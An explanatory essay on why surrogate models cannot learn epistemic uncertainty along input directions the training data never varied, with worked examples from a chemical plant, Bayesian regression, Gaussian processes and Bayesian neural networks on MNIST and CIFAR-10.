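# Why epistemic uncertainty cannot be learned in directions the training data never varied

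## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Engineers, chemists and biologists often have plenty of records from past experiments and little money for new ones. They can fit a model to the records and have a computer search it for a better design. This *surrogate model* stands in for the true objective during the search. Many surrogates also give an uncertainty for each prediction, which the search can use to avoid designs the records do not cover. But if an input had the same value in every record, the records contain no evidence about what happens when it changes, so the uncertainty given for a changed value has to come from something other than the records.

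Suppose a chemical plant has logged 400 runs of a gas-phase reaction. The operators varied the temperature, the feed rate and the amount of inert gas in the feed, and recorded the yield, the percentage of raw material that became product. They kept the pressure at 5 bar throughout. Such records are normal because plants control their processes to limit variation, as Quality Digest notes in a warning about modelling from historical data. The statistician George Box called records that nobody designed as an experiment "happenstance data". In *Quality Quandaries*, Box (1996) warned that a regression on them may predict future values well and still be badly misleading about what causes what.

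An engineer now fits a surrogate to the 400 runs and hands it to an optimizer, a program that searches for the settings with the highest predicted yield. The optimizer may pick any pressure from 1 to 10 bar. Because pressure is one of its inputs, the surrogate predicts a yield at 8 bar just as it does at 5 bar.

A Bayesian surrogate starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before the data. A hypothesis here is one complete account of how yield depends on the settings. Neural networks have something like a prior too, because their architecture and training settings make them more likely to learn some functions than others. Updating the prior on the 400 runs gives the *posterior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data. If the hypotheses that remain plausible predict different yields at some setting, the surrogate has *epistemic uncertainty* there, which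 comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome itself, such as the scatter between two runs at identical settings. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

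The *support* of the training data is the region of input space from which training examples can come. For the plant, the support is a flat slice at 5 bar, and pressure is an *unvaried direction*. A combination of inputs can also be an unvaried direction. If the operators had always added one bar for every ten degrees of heating, temperature and pressure would both vary, but temperature minus ten times pressure would be the same in every run, and the runs could not be used to separate the effect of heat from the effect of pressure. In general, a direction v is unvaried if v·x has the same value for every training input x.

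### Searching a model instead of the plant

Machine-learning researchers call the engineer's task offline model-based optimization. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews its use in protein engineering, materials discovery and the design of neural networks. The engineer has a fixed set of inputs with measured outcomes and can measure nothing more until the search is over. She fits a model by minimizing its average squared error on those records. The search then starts from some design, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the model's prediction rises fastest, and proposes the design where it stops. For the plant, the squared error does not constrain how the prediction changes with pressure. The first step can therefore move the pressure away from 5 bar based on a slope that no run has tested.

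Searches of this kind tend to end where the model overestimates. Each prediction is the true value plus an error, so picking the highest prediction favours a large positive error as much as a good design. Errors stay small where the model was trained on many runs and can grow large elsewhere. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes how the optimizer tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data because the prediction error there is favourable. *Diversity By Design* (2025) likewise describes surrogates overestimating unfamiliar designs, and Kim and colleagues call the effect "objective hacking".

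Good accuracy on the records does not rule this out. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review proofs by Balkanski and co-workers that, for some problems, no algorithm can find a reasonable solution from a feasible number of samples. This is true even though these problems are easy to optimize when the objective is known, and a learner can approximate the objective well on most inputs from samples. The samples almost never reveal the details that determine where the optimum is, though nearly everything else about the function is easy to learn. The same difficulty is more extreme with the 5-bar records, where a surrogate could pass every test on held-out runs and still be wrong at every other pressure.

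Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give an upper bound on how often a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The bound grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the training data, so the guarantee weakens as that distance increases. The search can still succeed, because a surrogate can be right far from its data if its assumptions happen to be right.

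When new measurements are possible, a search often tries uncertain designs in order to learn from them. An offline search cannot correct its mistakes this way, so, as Kim and colleagues explain, offline methods often avoid regions of high uncertainty. A common way to do this is to maximize a *lower confidence bound*, which is the predicted value minus a penalty weight κ times the reported standard deviation. The method depends on the standard deviation being large wherever the prediction is unreliable, and Kim and colleagues judge that the usual estimates for neural networks do not yet provide a robust solution.

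### The claim

Write the true yield as f(z, p), where p is the pressure and z stands for all the other settings. It splits into two parts:

f(z, p) = g(z) + h(z, p), with g(z) = f(z, 5) and h(z, 5) = 0.

Here g is the yield at 5 bar and h is the change in yield from moving to another pressure. All 400 runs measured g plus noise. The probability of the records under any hypothesis therefore depends on g alone, and h could be anything at all without changing it. Statisticians call such a quantity *non-identified*. Bayes' rule then gives

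p(h | g, data) = p(h | g).

Once g is known, the data provide no further information about h. They can change beliefs about h only by changing beliefs about g, and only if the prior linked the two. If the prior treats g and h as independent, the posterior for the pressure effect equals its prior.

If the training data never varied in some direction, they carry no information about the effect of moving in that direction, except through assumptions that link that effect to something that did vary. The model still produces an uncertainty estimate for such a move, and those assumptions determine its size.

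The formula assumes that the choice of 5 bar carries no information about h. If the operators chose it because early trials at 8 bar went badly, that history is evidence about h. But the history is in the operators' memories, not in the 400 records, so a surrogate fitted only to the records can't use it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose the pressure effect is a straight line, and two engineers both expect a gain of 2 percentage points per bar. The first gives that slope a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the second gives it 5. Both surrogates predict a yield of 80% for the best settings at 5 bar, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 86% for the same settings at 8 bar. The standard deviation at 8 bar is about 1.8 points for the first engineer and about 15 for the second. With κ = 2, the lower confidence bound at 5 bar is 78%. At 8 bar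 it is about 82% for the first engineer, whose optimizer raises the pressure, and about 56% for the second, whose optimizer does not. The two surrogates make identical predictions for all 400 runs, and another 4,000 runs at 5 bar would not help choose between them.

The reported uncertainty can be too large as well as too small. If the true slope is close to 2 points per bar, the second engineer's 15 points of doubt are excessive, and the plant misses a real gain. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out a linear case for an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. In that case, the scale of the random starting weights sets the reported variance, and the ratio of that variance to the correct one can be arbitrarily large or small. Underestimates matter more for safety because they let a search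 proceed, but the argument does not establish which way a given model will err.

The claim still allows a model to detect that the pressure was constant. The pressure column holds 400 copies of the number 5, which one line of code can check. A *novelty detector*, a method that scores how unlike the training inputs a new input is, can flag 8 bar without predicting any yield. The glider-wing project used such a check to bar the optimizer from shapes too far from their 20 nearest neighbours in the training set. But the column of 5s cannot show how much the yield would change with pressure. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, but a prior then has to set how fast the uncertainty grows with distance and what value it grows to, as ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out.

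Knowledge from outside the 400 runs could help. The operators varied the amount of inert gas in the feed, which changes the partial pressures of the reactants, the share of the total pressure that each contributes. If the yield depends on total pressure only through those partial pressures, the 5-bar runs are informative about other total pressures. In the notation above, this assumption links h to g. It may be excellent chemistry, but the evidence for it comes from elsewhere, because total pressure never changed in the 400 runs. Records from a sister plant would also help, as would an *off-support probe*, a deliberate measurement at an input the training process would never have produced, such as a single run at 8 bar.

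### What "reducible" leaves out

The standard definition of epistemic uncertainty makes this hard to see. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it the reducible part of total uncertainty. In engineering, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) counts an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model.

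Uncertainty about the yield at 8 bar is epistemic in any ordinary sense, because someone who understood the reaction well enough would have none. Runs at 8 bar would reduce it, but more of the 5 bar runs that the plant produces every day would not. The phrase "enough data" does not distinguish between these two cases.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman see the difficulty and ask what "reducible" means. To answer this, they hold the learning problem fixed, including the probability distribution that generates inputs and outcomes, and let only the number of observations grow. In the limit, they write, a consistent learner identifies the best hypothesis, the one with the lowest expected loss. But that expected loss is an average over the same distribution. If every input from it has a pressure of 5 bar, then all hypotheses that agree at 5 bar have the same expected loss, however much they differ at 8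 bar. The learner can reach the limit, with no reducible uncertainty left in this sense, and still be as uncertain about 8 bar as it was at the start.

Kendall and Gal's own measurements only partly fit the definition. They trained a network to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D dataset. On test images from the same dataset, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, as the definition implies it should. They also trained a network to label the parts of road scenes and tested it on photographs of indoor rooms. When they trained it on four times as many road scenes, its epistemic variance on the indoor photographs rose slightly, from 0.0109 to 0.0118. Kendall and Gal make an exception for out-of-distribution data in the caption to these results, but not in the famous sentence in the abstract.

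On the indoor images, by contrast, the depth network's epistemic variance fell from 15.0 to 4.87 when the Make3D training set grew fourfold, even though none of the added data came from the indoor set. The network may have learned depth cues that also apply to rooms, or the variance may have fallen for unrelated reasons. Kendall and Gal don't report the network's error on the indoor images, so we can't check whether the smaller variance was justified. The indoor images are also a less clear-cut example than a constant pressure, because they differ from the training images in many ways at once and still have much in common with them.

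Later authors have tried to fix the terminology. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), argue that how far uncertainty will fall depends on the process that generates the new data, and they criticize Kendall and Gal for misleading implications on this point. The informal definition in ICLR Blogposts includes the missing condition by specifying training on more data "from new regions". Young goes furthest, proving that the definition conflicts with the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is the information that the true hypothesis would provide about the outcome. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which shrinks with more data from the same source, and a mechanism-reducible part, which shrinks only when the source changes. In the plant example, the uncertainty about pressure is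 mechanism-reducible.

Young accepts that most practitioners, if asked, would say "reducible" has always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, but argues that they build their tools on the literal reading of the definition. Researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and some automated systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. This seems right as a description of practice. At the plant, an engineer who sees a large epistemic uncertainty at 8 bar, and has learned that such uncertainty goes away with more data, may well waste another thousand runs at 5 bar.

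## Two models in which the result can be calculated exactly

Bayes' rule explains why those extra runs at 5 bar would be wasted. Take two hypotheses, A and B. The odds between them after the data are

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The last factor is the odds before the data. The factor in front of it, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the data were under A and under B. If every example the training process could produce has the same probability under A and B, this ratio is 1 for a dataset of any size, and the odds after the data equal the odds before it.

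Econometricians call two such hypotheses *observationally equivalent*. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) uses the term for two parameter values that imply the same probability distribution for the data. At the plant, "pressure makes no difference" and "each extra bar adds 5 points of yield" are observationally equivalent if they predict the same yields at 5 bar. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, warns that a single number for epistemic uncertainty can mislead in such cases, because it suggests that only more data or better parameter estimates are needed.

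Data can still change the probability of one hypothesis without changing its odds against an equivalent one. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, discusses the example of a plane that has crashed in one of several regions. Suppose there are three regions, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a search of region 1 would find the plane 80% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probabilities become 17%, 50% and 33%. Region 2's probability rises from 30% to 50% although nobody searched there, but its odds against region 3 stay at three to two, because the search of region 1 was certain to find nothing if the plane was in either region.

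Young's proof about the definition of epistemic uncertainty uses an even smaller example. The input X is either 0 or 1. A fair coin flip first sets a hidden bit J. At X = 0, every label is a fresh coin flip, independent of J. At X = 1, the label equals J. All the training examples have X = 0, and the learner must predict the label at X = 1.

Both values of J give every training label a probability of one half, so a learner that starts with even odds on J still has even odds, or one bit of uncertainty, after a billion examples. None of this uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, because anyone who knew J could predict the label at X = 1 with certainty. A single example from X = 1 would reveal J and remove all of the uncertainty.

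Young gets the contradiction directly from this. The standard measure counts the whole bit as epistemic. By the standard definition the bit is not epistemic, because more training data never reduce it. It would therefore have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero.

The learner's forecast of 50% at X = 1 is correct because Young specified a fair coin for J. Across many problems of this kind, half of the labels at X = 1 are 1, so the forecast passes every test of calibration, as Young points out. A learner whose prior gave J = 1 a probability of 90% would report about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and no training example would be evidence against that prior.

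Young analyzes a noisy version in which a few training examples come from X = 1 and their labels match J only with some probability. If any fraction above zero of the examples comes from X = 1, the epistemic uncertainty eventually shrinks toward zero, but this can take a very long time. If labels match J 90% of the time and at most one example in 1,280 comes from X = 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains, on average, after 1,000 examples.

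### Linear regression

Real records are often like that last case, with a pressure column that wobbles a little around 5 bar. Linear regression gives an exact formula for how much a small wobble is worth. The model predicts the yield as an intercept plus a slope times each input, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, put a Gaussian prior on these weights and show that the posterior is Gaussian too. Its covariance matrix is the inverse of

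A = XXᵀ/σ² + Σ⁻¹,

where X holds the training inputs, one example per column, and Σ is the covariance of the prior. The first term comes from the data and the second from the prior.

The case of one input shows what this means. Subtract the average from the input, so that its values x₁, …, xₙ sum to zero, and give its slope w a prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Centring the input in this way separates the slope from the intercept. As a function of w, the log of the posterior is then a constant plus

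−w²/(2τ²) − Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/(2σ²).

Collecting the terms in w² gives −½(1/τ² + Σxᵢ²/σ²)w². In a Gaussian, the bracket is one over the variance. Since Σxᵢ² is n times v, the variance of the input in the data, we get

Var(w | data) = 1 / (1/τ² + n·v/σ²).

When there are several inputs and every slope has the same prior variance τ², this formula holds for any direction that is uncorrelated in the data with the directions perpendicular to it. An unvaried direction always meets this condition because its centred value is zero in every example. The table gives the posterior variance for τ = σ = 1.

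| Variance of the direction in the data | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v = 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| v = 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the posterior variance equals the prior variance for any n. In the second row, the data identify the slope, but 1,000 examples remove only 9% of the prior variance. For most purposes, a direction that varies this little is effectively constant until the dataset is very large.

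A move of δ along an unvaried direction adds δ²τ² to the variance of the prediction, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the data. The rate is τ, which the engineer chose before seeing any runs. The recorded yields do not affect it, because in Rasmussen and Williams's formulas the outputs enter only the mean of the posterior. For given values of σ and τ, 400 very surprising yields therefore leave the same uncertainty as 400 unsurprising ones.

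The formula also assumes that the recorded variance v reflects real changes in pressure. Suppose the true pressure never moved, but the gauge has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar. The second engineer from the earlier example expects 2 points of yield per bar, with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise in the yields is 2 points. With 400 runs, n·v/σ² is 0.25, and the standard deviation of the slope falls from 5 to 1.9. The estimate falls from 2 to about 0.3 on average, because the yields have no relation to the gauge's errors. The surrogate therefore predicts with fairly low uncertainty that pressure has little effect on yield, solely because of gauge noise.

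### An input that was constant at something other than zero

That derivation relied on centring the inputs. Suppose an engineer instead uses raw readings of an input that always had the value c. The model is y = b + w·x plus noise, and the intercept b and the slope w have independent priors, each with mean 0 and variance τ². The expected output of every run is then m = b + cw. With enough runs the engineer knows m almost exactly, but cannot tell from any number of runs how much of it is b and how much is cw.

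The posterior still gives an answer. Under the prior, m has variance (1 + c²)τ² and its covariance with w is cτ². The usual rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another then gives

mean of w = cm/(1 + c²), variance of w = τ²/(1 + c²).

With c = 1, m = 20 and τ = 10, the slope is 10 ± 7.1. The estimated effect is positive and less uncertain than it was under the prior, even though the input never changed. Rasmussen and Williams treat the intercept as the weight on an extra input that always equals one. When c = 1, the model therefore has two identical inputs, and the prior divides the 20 equally between their weights, which gives a slope of 10.

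Now the engineer records the same input as its distance from c. The column is all zeros, so the intercept accounts for the whole 20 and the slope is 0 ± 10. The prior has changed, although the process and the measurements are the same, because giving independent priors to the slope and the output at x = 0 is a different assumption from giving them to the slope and the output at x = c.

The effect can be much larger in realistic units. Suppose the best settings at the plant yield 80%, every entry in the pressure column is 5 bar, and both priors have a standard deviation of 10. The estimated slope is then 15.4 ± 2.0 points per bar. At 8 bar the surrogate predicts a yield of 126%, with a standard deviation of 6, so an optimizer would favor that pressure. If the engineer first subtracts 5 from the pressure column, the prediction at 8 bar is 80 ± 30%. The raw version goes wrong because its prior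 implies that the yield at 0 bar is probably within 20 points of zero, and a straight line from there to 80% at 5 bar has to climb steeply. In effect, the prior adds an observation at 0 bar. Subtracting the average from the yields instead would remove the false slope, but the slope's standard deviation would still be 2.0 rather than 10.

A similar problem arises when two inputs always changed in a fixed ratio, such as pressure rising one bar for every ten degrees of heating. If both inputs are centred and their slopes, per degree and per bar, have the same prior, the posterior means attribute 99% of the joint effect to temperature and 1% to pressure. If the log recorded pressure in tenths of a bar and the slopes still had the same prior, the split would be 50–50.

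### What the data leave unchanged

In these examples, the posterior for the pressure effect equals the prior only when the pressure column is centred. The claim that holds whether or not the column is centred has been in the statistical literature for half a century.

Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulties in the Bayesian approach". Statisticians often quote that sentence alone, but the surrounding passage, reproduced in Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*, is more careful. Lindley considers a parameter that does not appear in the likelihood (the probability of the data as a function of the parameters), such as one that least squares cannot estimate. Given the values of the other parameters, the data do not change this parameter's distribution. Its distribution on its own usually does change, because the data change beliefs about the other parameters.

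The conditional statement is the precise form of the claim, and the formula for the plant was one case of it. In general, let m stand for everything about the hypothesis that affects the probability of the training data, and let w be any other quantity. Since the data leave p(w | m) unchanged, averaging over what is still uncertain about m gives

p(w | data) = ∫ p(w | m) p(m | data) dm.

The data appear only in the second factor. The prior alone determines the first, which converts beliefs about m into beliefs about w. In the intercept example with c = 1 and τ = 10, the first factor gives w a mean of m/2 and a standard deviation of 7.1. The runs show that m is 20, so the posterior of w has mean 10 and standard deviation 7.1. If m and w are independent under the prior, as they are after centring, the first factor doesn't depend on m, and the posterior of w equals its prior. *Dangers of Bayesian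 Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for a neural-network weight whose input is always zero.

San Martín and González (2010) asked how far data update beliefs about an unidentified parameter, and San Martín later used the integral above to respond to Lindley's sentence. A Bayesian can always compute a posterior for such a parameter, but learns nothing from it beyond what the data showed about the identified parameter. This seems to me the right way to read the 10 ± 7.1.

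 The runs supplied the number 20, and everything else in that answer was in the prior.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says there is "no Bayesian free lunch" in such models. A Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to one, but some quantities always have the same distribution before and after the data. In the intercept example with c = 1, one such quantity is the slope minus the intercept, whose standard deviation is 14.1 both before the first run and after the last. Poirier warns that with an improper prior, such as a flat prior over all real numbers, the posterior can also be improper. If b and w both have flat priors here, the slope has no finite posterior uncertainty.

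Identification is a property of the likelihood, so whether a quantity is identified does not depend on the prior and is the same for Bayesians and everyone else. Florens and Simoni credit Joseph Kadane with making this observation in 1974. *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* (Aldrich, 2002) describes a long debate in which statisticians at first disagreed about whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior.

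Gelman (2022), in *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference*, doubts that any strict definition of identifiability is useful in Bayesian work, because with a proper prior everything is "a little bit identified", and with finite data nothing is completely identified. Gelman would prefer tools that measure how much the prior contributes. This is fair for nearly constant directions, where the difference between v = 0 and v = 0.0001 hardly matters for 1,000 examples. In the centred regression, the posterior variance divided by the prior variance is such a measure, since it equals the share of the posterior precision (one over the variance) that comes from the prior. For the three values of v in the table, this share is 100%, 91% and 9% at n = 1,000.

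But the same ratio fails in the intercept example, where the variance of the slope falls from 100 to 50, as though the data had supplied half of the precision. A better check is to refit the model with a different prior. In the intercept example, doubling τ doubles the standard deviation of the slope, however many runs there are. For a centred direction with v = 0.01 and n = 1,000, doubling τ from 1 to 2 raises the standard deviation by less than 4%.

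### Gaussian processes

A straight line is a poor surrogate for most design problems, and engineers often use a Gaussian process instead. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function, or kernel, says how strongly the outputs at two inputs x and x′ go together. A common choice is

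k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σ (x_d − x′_d)²/ℓ_d²),

where the sum runs over the inputs d = 1, 2, and so on. The constant s is the standard deviation of the output before any data. Each input has its own length scale ℓ_d, which is roughly how far that input must move before the output can change much.

The usual way to set s and the length scales is to choose the values that make the recorded outputs most probable. The log of that probability is

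−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π,

where y lists the outputs, measured from their average, and K is the matrix of covariances between every pair of training examples, with the noise variance added on the diagonal. The length scales enter this formula only through K, and K contains the inputs only as differences between examples. For the pressure column every difference is zero. The pressure term is 0/ℓ² in every entry of K, so the length scale for pressure drops out. Any positive value fits the 400 runs exactly as well as any other.

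That length scale has a large effect on predictions at other pressures. Let ρ = exp(−δ²/(2ℓ²)) be the correlation, under the prior, between the yields at 5 bar and at 5 + δ bar with all other settings the same. The yield at the new pressure, measured from the average, is then

f(z, 5 + δ) = ρ·f(z, 5) + r,

where the remainder r has variance (1 − ρ²)s². The kernel makes r uncorrelated with the yield at every setting at 5 bar, and for jointly Gaussian variables that means independent. The runs therefore reduce the uncertainty in the first term and leave r alone. If v₀ is the variance that remains at 5 bar, the variance at the new pressure is

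(1 − ρ²)s² + ρ²v₀.

With s = 1, v₀ = 0.01 and δ = 1, the standard deviation at 5 bar is 0.1. At 6 bar it is 0.99 if ℓ = 0.5, 0.80 if ℓ = 1, and 0.14 if ℓ = 10. The uncertainty at 6 bar is therefore almost as large as it would be with no data if ℓ = 0.5, but nearly as small as at 5 bar if ℓ = 10. The prediction also moves back toward the average yield, keeping 14%, 61% or 99.5% of its distance from that average for the three values of ℓ.

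In practice ℓ still has to be given a value, and often that value is the starting point of a numerical search. Gramacy's *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of a textbook on surrogates, derives the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a length scale, which is calculated from the squared distances between training inputs. For a constant input with its own length scale, those distances are all zero, so the slope is zero everywhere and a search that follows slopes leaves the length scale where it began. In one of Gramacy's examples, the search starts at 0.1 and may go up to 10, on a scale where the correlation at distance δ is exp(−δ²/θ). It ends at 0.92 because the inputs varied. The length scale of a constant input would have stayed at 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 1.00 one unit away, with s and v₀ as before. If the search had started at the upper limit of 10, the standard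 deviation would have been 0.44.

Putting a prior on the length scale and averaging over it avoids the arbitrary starting value. But if that prior is independent of the other settings, the posterior for a constant input's length scale is the same as its prior. *Bayesian Inference of Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters* (Betancourt, 2017), a tutorial since replaced by a newer version, shows how extreme the result can be with a uniform prior. Its example has inputs between −10 and 10, so the data cannot distinguish among length scales above about 20. The posterior mean was 9 × 10³⁰⁷, close to the largest number the software can store.

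Every training input has the same pressure, so the likelihood is the same for every pressure length scale. A uniform prior over a wide range of length scales would therefore leave nearly all the probability on very large ones. Then ρ is almost exactly 1, and the surrogate is almost as confident at 8 bar as at 5. Choosing a uniform prior to avoid assumptions about pressure would amount to assuming that pressure has no effect.

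Betancourt's first remedy is a prior whose width is a third of the range of the inputs. That range is zero for the pressure column, so the remedy would push ℓ to zero and give the full standard deviation s after the slightest change in pressure. Betancourt warns that a prior taken from the observed range restricts the model to that range. The tutorial's other option is to use knowledge of the process itself, which is the only option that makes sense for a constant input.

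People often misread a long fitted length scale as a sign that the input is irrelevant. Giving each input its own length scale is called automatic relevance determination. *Gaussian Processes*, in the guide to the Bayesian modelling language Stan, calls that name misleading, because a length scale reflects how nonlinear the input's effect is and also depends on the input's units. For an input that never varied, a long length scale reflects neither. If all the inputs shared one length scale, the runs would inform it, but only because the engineer had assumed that pressure acts on the same scale as temperature and feed rate.

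The other constant, s, is an upper limit on the reported standard deviation, however far the pressure moves (so long as v₀ is no larger than s²). The engineer can estimate s from the runs, but her estimate reflects only how much the yield varies with temperature, feed rate and inert gas at 5 bar. If pressure affects the yield much more strongly than those inputs do, the surrogate will be overconfident at every other pressure, even with the shortest length scale.

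Young builds a Gaussian-process version of the two-region example around this possibility. All the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. Under one hypothesis the function has the same amplitude everywhere, and under the other its amplitude grows outside that interval. The two hypotheses are identical inside the interval, so no training example can favour either. Young calculates how much uncertainty about the output at x = 4 comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true. This uncertainty rises with more training data, from 0.0115 nats with 2 examples to 0.0145 with 32 (one bit is 0.69 nats). It rises because more examples near the edge of the interval make the prediction at x = 4 more precise under each hypothesis, so the two predictions overlap less and it matters more which hypothesis is right. At x = 8, which is too far away for the examples to affect either prediction noticeably, the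 uncertainty stays at 0.1155 nats as examples are added.

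## Bayesian neural networks and pixels that are always black

A Gaussian process can have a length scale for each input, so an engineer can look up the setting that determines the uncertainty at 8 bar. A neural network has thousands or millions of weights, and nobody chooses the prior for any one of them with a particular input in mind. Izmailov and colleagues showed that unvaried directions cause the same problem in Bayesian neural networks and can ruin their predictions as well as their uncertainty estimates.

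Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The digits sit in the middle, so many pixels near the edges are black, with a value of zero, in all 60,000 training images. Each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a pixel is always zero, its product with any weight is also zero, so the weight has no effect on the output for any training image.

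A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over all its weights, usually an independent zero-mean Gaussian for each. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior. Ordinary training searches for a single network. When training includes a penalty on the squared weights, this is the network with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network.

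Let w be the weight of a pixel that is always black, and W all the other weights. If w and W are independent under the prior, then

p(w, W | data) ∝ p(data | W) · p(W) · p(w).

Only the last factor contains w, so the posterior of w equals its prior. In the MAP network, w takes the value that maximizes p(w), which is zero for this Gaussian.

Suppose a damaged test image has a white pixel in one corner. The MAP network multiplies it by zero, so its output does not change. Each network in the Bayesian average multiplies it by a random weight drawn from the prior. These weights average to zero, so in Bayesian linear regression their effects cancel in the mean prediction and only the uncertainty grows.

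In a ReLU network, positive and negative samples of the white pixel's weight w do not cancel. Suppose a neuron's input would be zero without the pixel, the pixel has value x, and the prior standard deviation of w is α. ReLU outputs zero in the half of the sampled networks where w is negative, but passes on the positive input in the other half, so the neuron's average output rises from zero to about 0.4αx. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the other weights are bounded and no two classes are nearly tied, the class that a sampled network predicts stops depending on the rest of the image once the pixel is bright enough.

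### From single pixels to directions

A constant pixel is easy to find and delete. A constant combination of pixels is harder to notice, and the main theorem covers those too. Suppose that every training image satisfies

c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀,

scaled so that the squares of all the c's sum to one. If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and the same variance, then for each neuron the combination

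c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b

has the same distribution after training as before, where b is the bias. The proof treats the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals one. It then rotates the coordinates so that the unvaried direction becomes a single input that is always zero. Rotation does not change a Gaussian prior of this kind, so the argument for a black pixel applies.

For a single input that always equals one, this combination is the weight minus the bias, apart from a constant factor, which is the same quantity that kept its prior in the regression with an uncentred input. The MAP network sets this difference to zero, so the weight equals the bias rather than zero. MAP predictions are exactly independent of departures from the hyperplane only if the hyperplane passes through the origin, as it does when the inputs are centred. Izmailov and colleagues state this independence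 informally, without that condition. A MAP network fitted to raw pressure readings could acquire a false slope, just as the regression did.

Convolutional networks need a separate argument because a corner pixel has no weight of its own. These networks slide a small filter, 5 × 5 pixels in these experiments, across the image and use the same filter weights at every position. The argument therefore depends on the set of all 5 × 5 patches in the training images. If some combination of pixel values is the same in every patch, the matching combination of filter weights and bias keeps its prior. Moving a digit sideways produces almost the same patches, and the Bayesian convolutional network handled such images well. Adding random noise to each pixel, however, produces patches unlike any in the training data.

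*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies weights that remain uncertain because a network can represent the same function in several ways. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. Young points out that this kind of uncertainty does not affect predictions. Uncertainty about the weights of always-black pixels does, because networks that agree on every training image can disagree when one of those pixels is not black.

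### What happened to real networks

The work began with a puzzle from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They had trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On clean test photographs, the Bayesian average was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On heavily pixelated photographs, which people could still recognize easily, the Bayesian average scored 44%, while the MAP network scored 69%.

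To find out why, Izmailov and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They sampled weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow. Even these networks took hours on eight processors. Each Bayesian prediction averaged the predictions of 90 sampled networks. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a single MAP network and an ensemble of ten, on clean images and on images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. They also tested the MNIST networks on photographs of house numbers, where the Bayesian convolutional network was almost 20 points less accurate than the MAP network.

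The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST. The middle row is for mean-field variational inference, an approximation that takes less computation and gives each weight an independent Gaussian posterior.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
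| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method closest to the true posterior, did far worse than mean-field inference on noise and brightness. Mean-field inference gives the weights independent posteriors, so it generally cannot keep one combination of weights as uncertain as the prior while fixing the others precisely. This inaccuracy removes some of the random variation that hurts the full Bayesian average. Directions that never varied in the training data do not explain every result in the table, though, since the MAP network did no better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on striped images.

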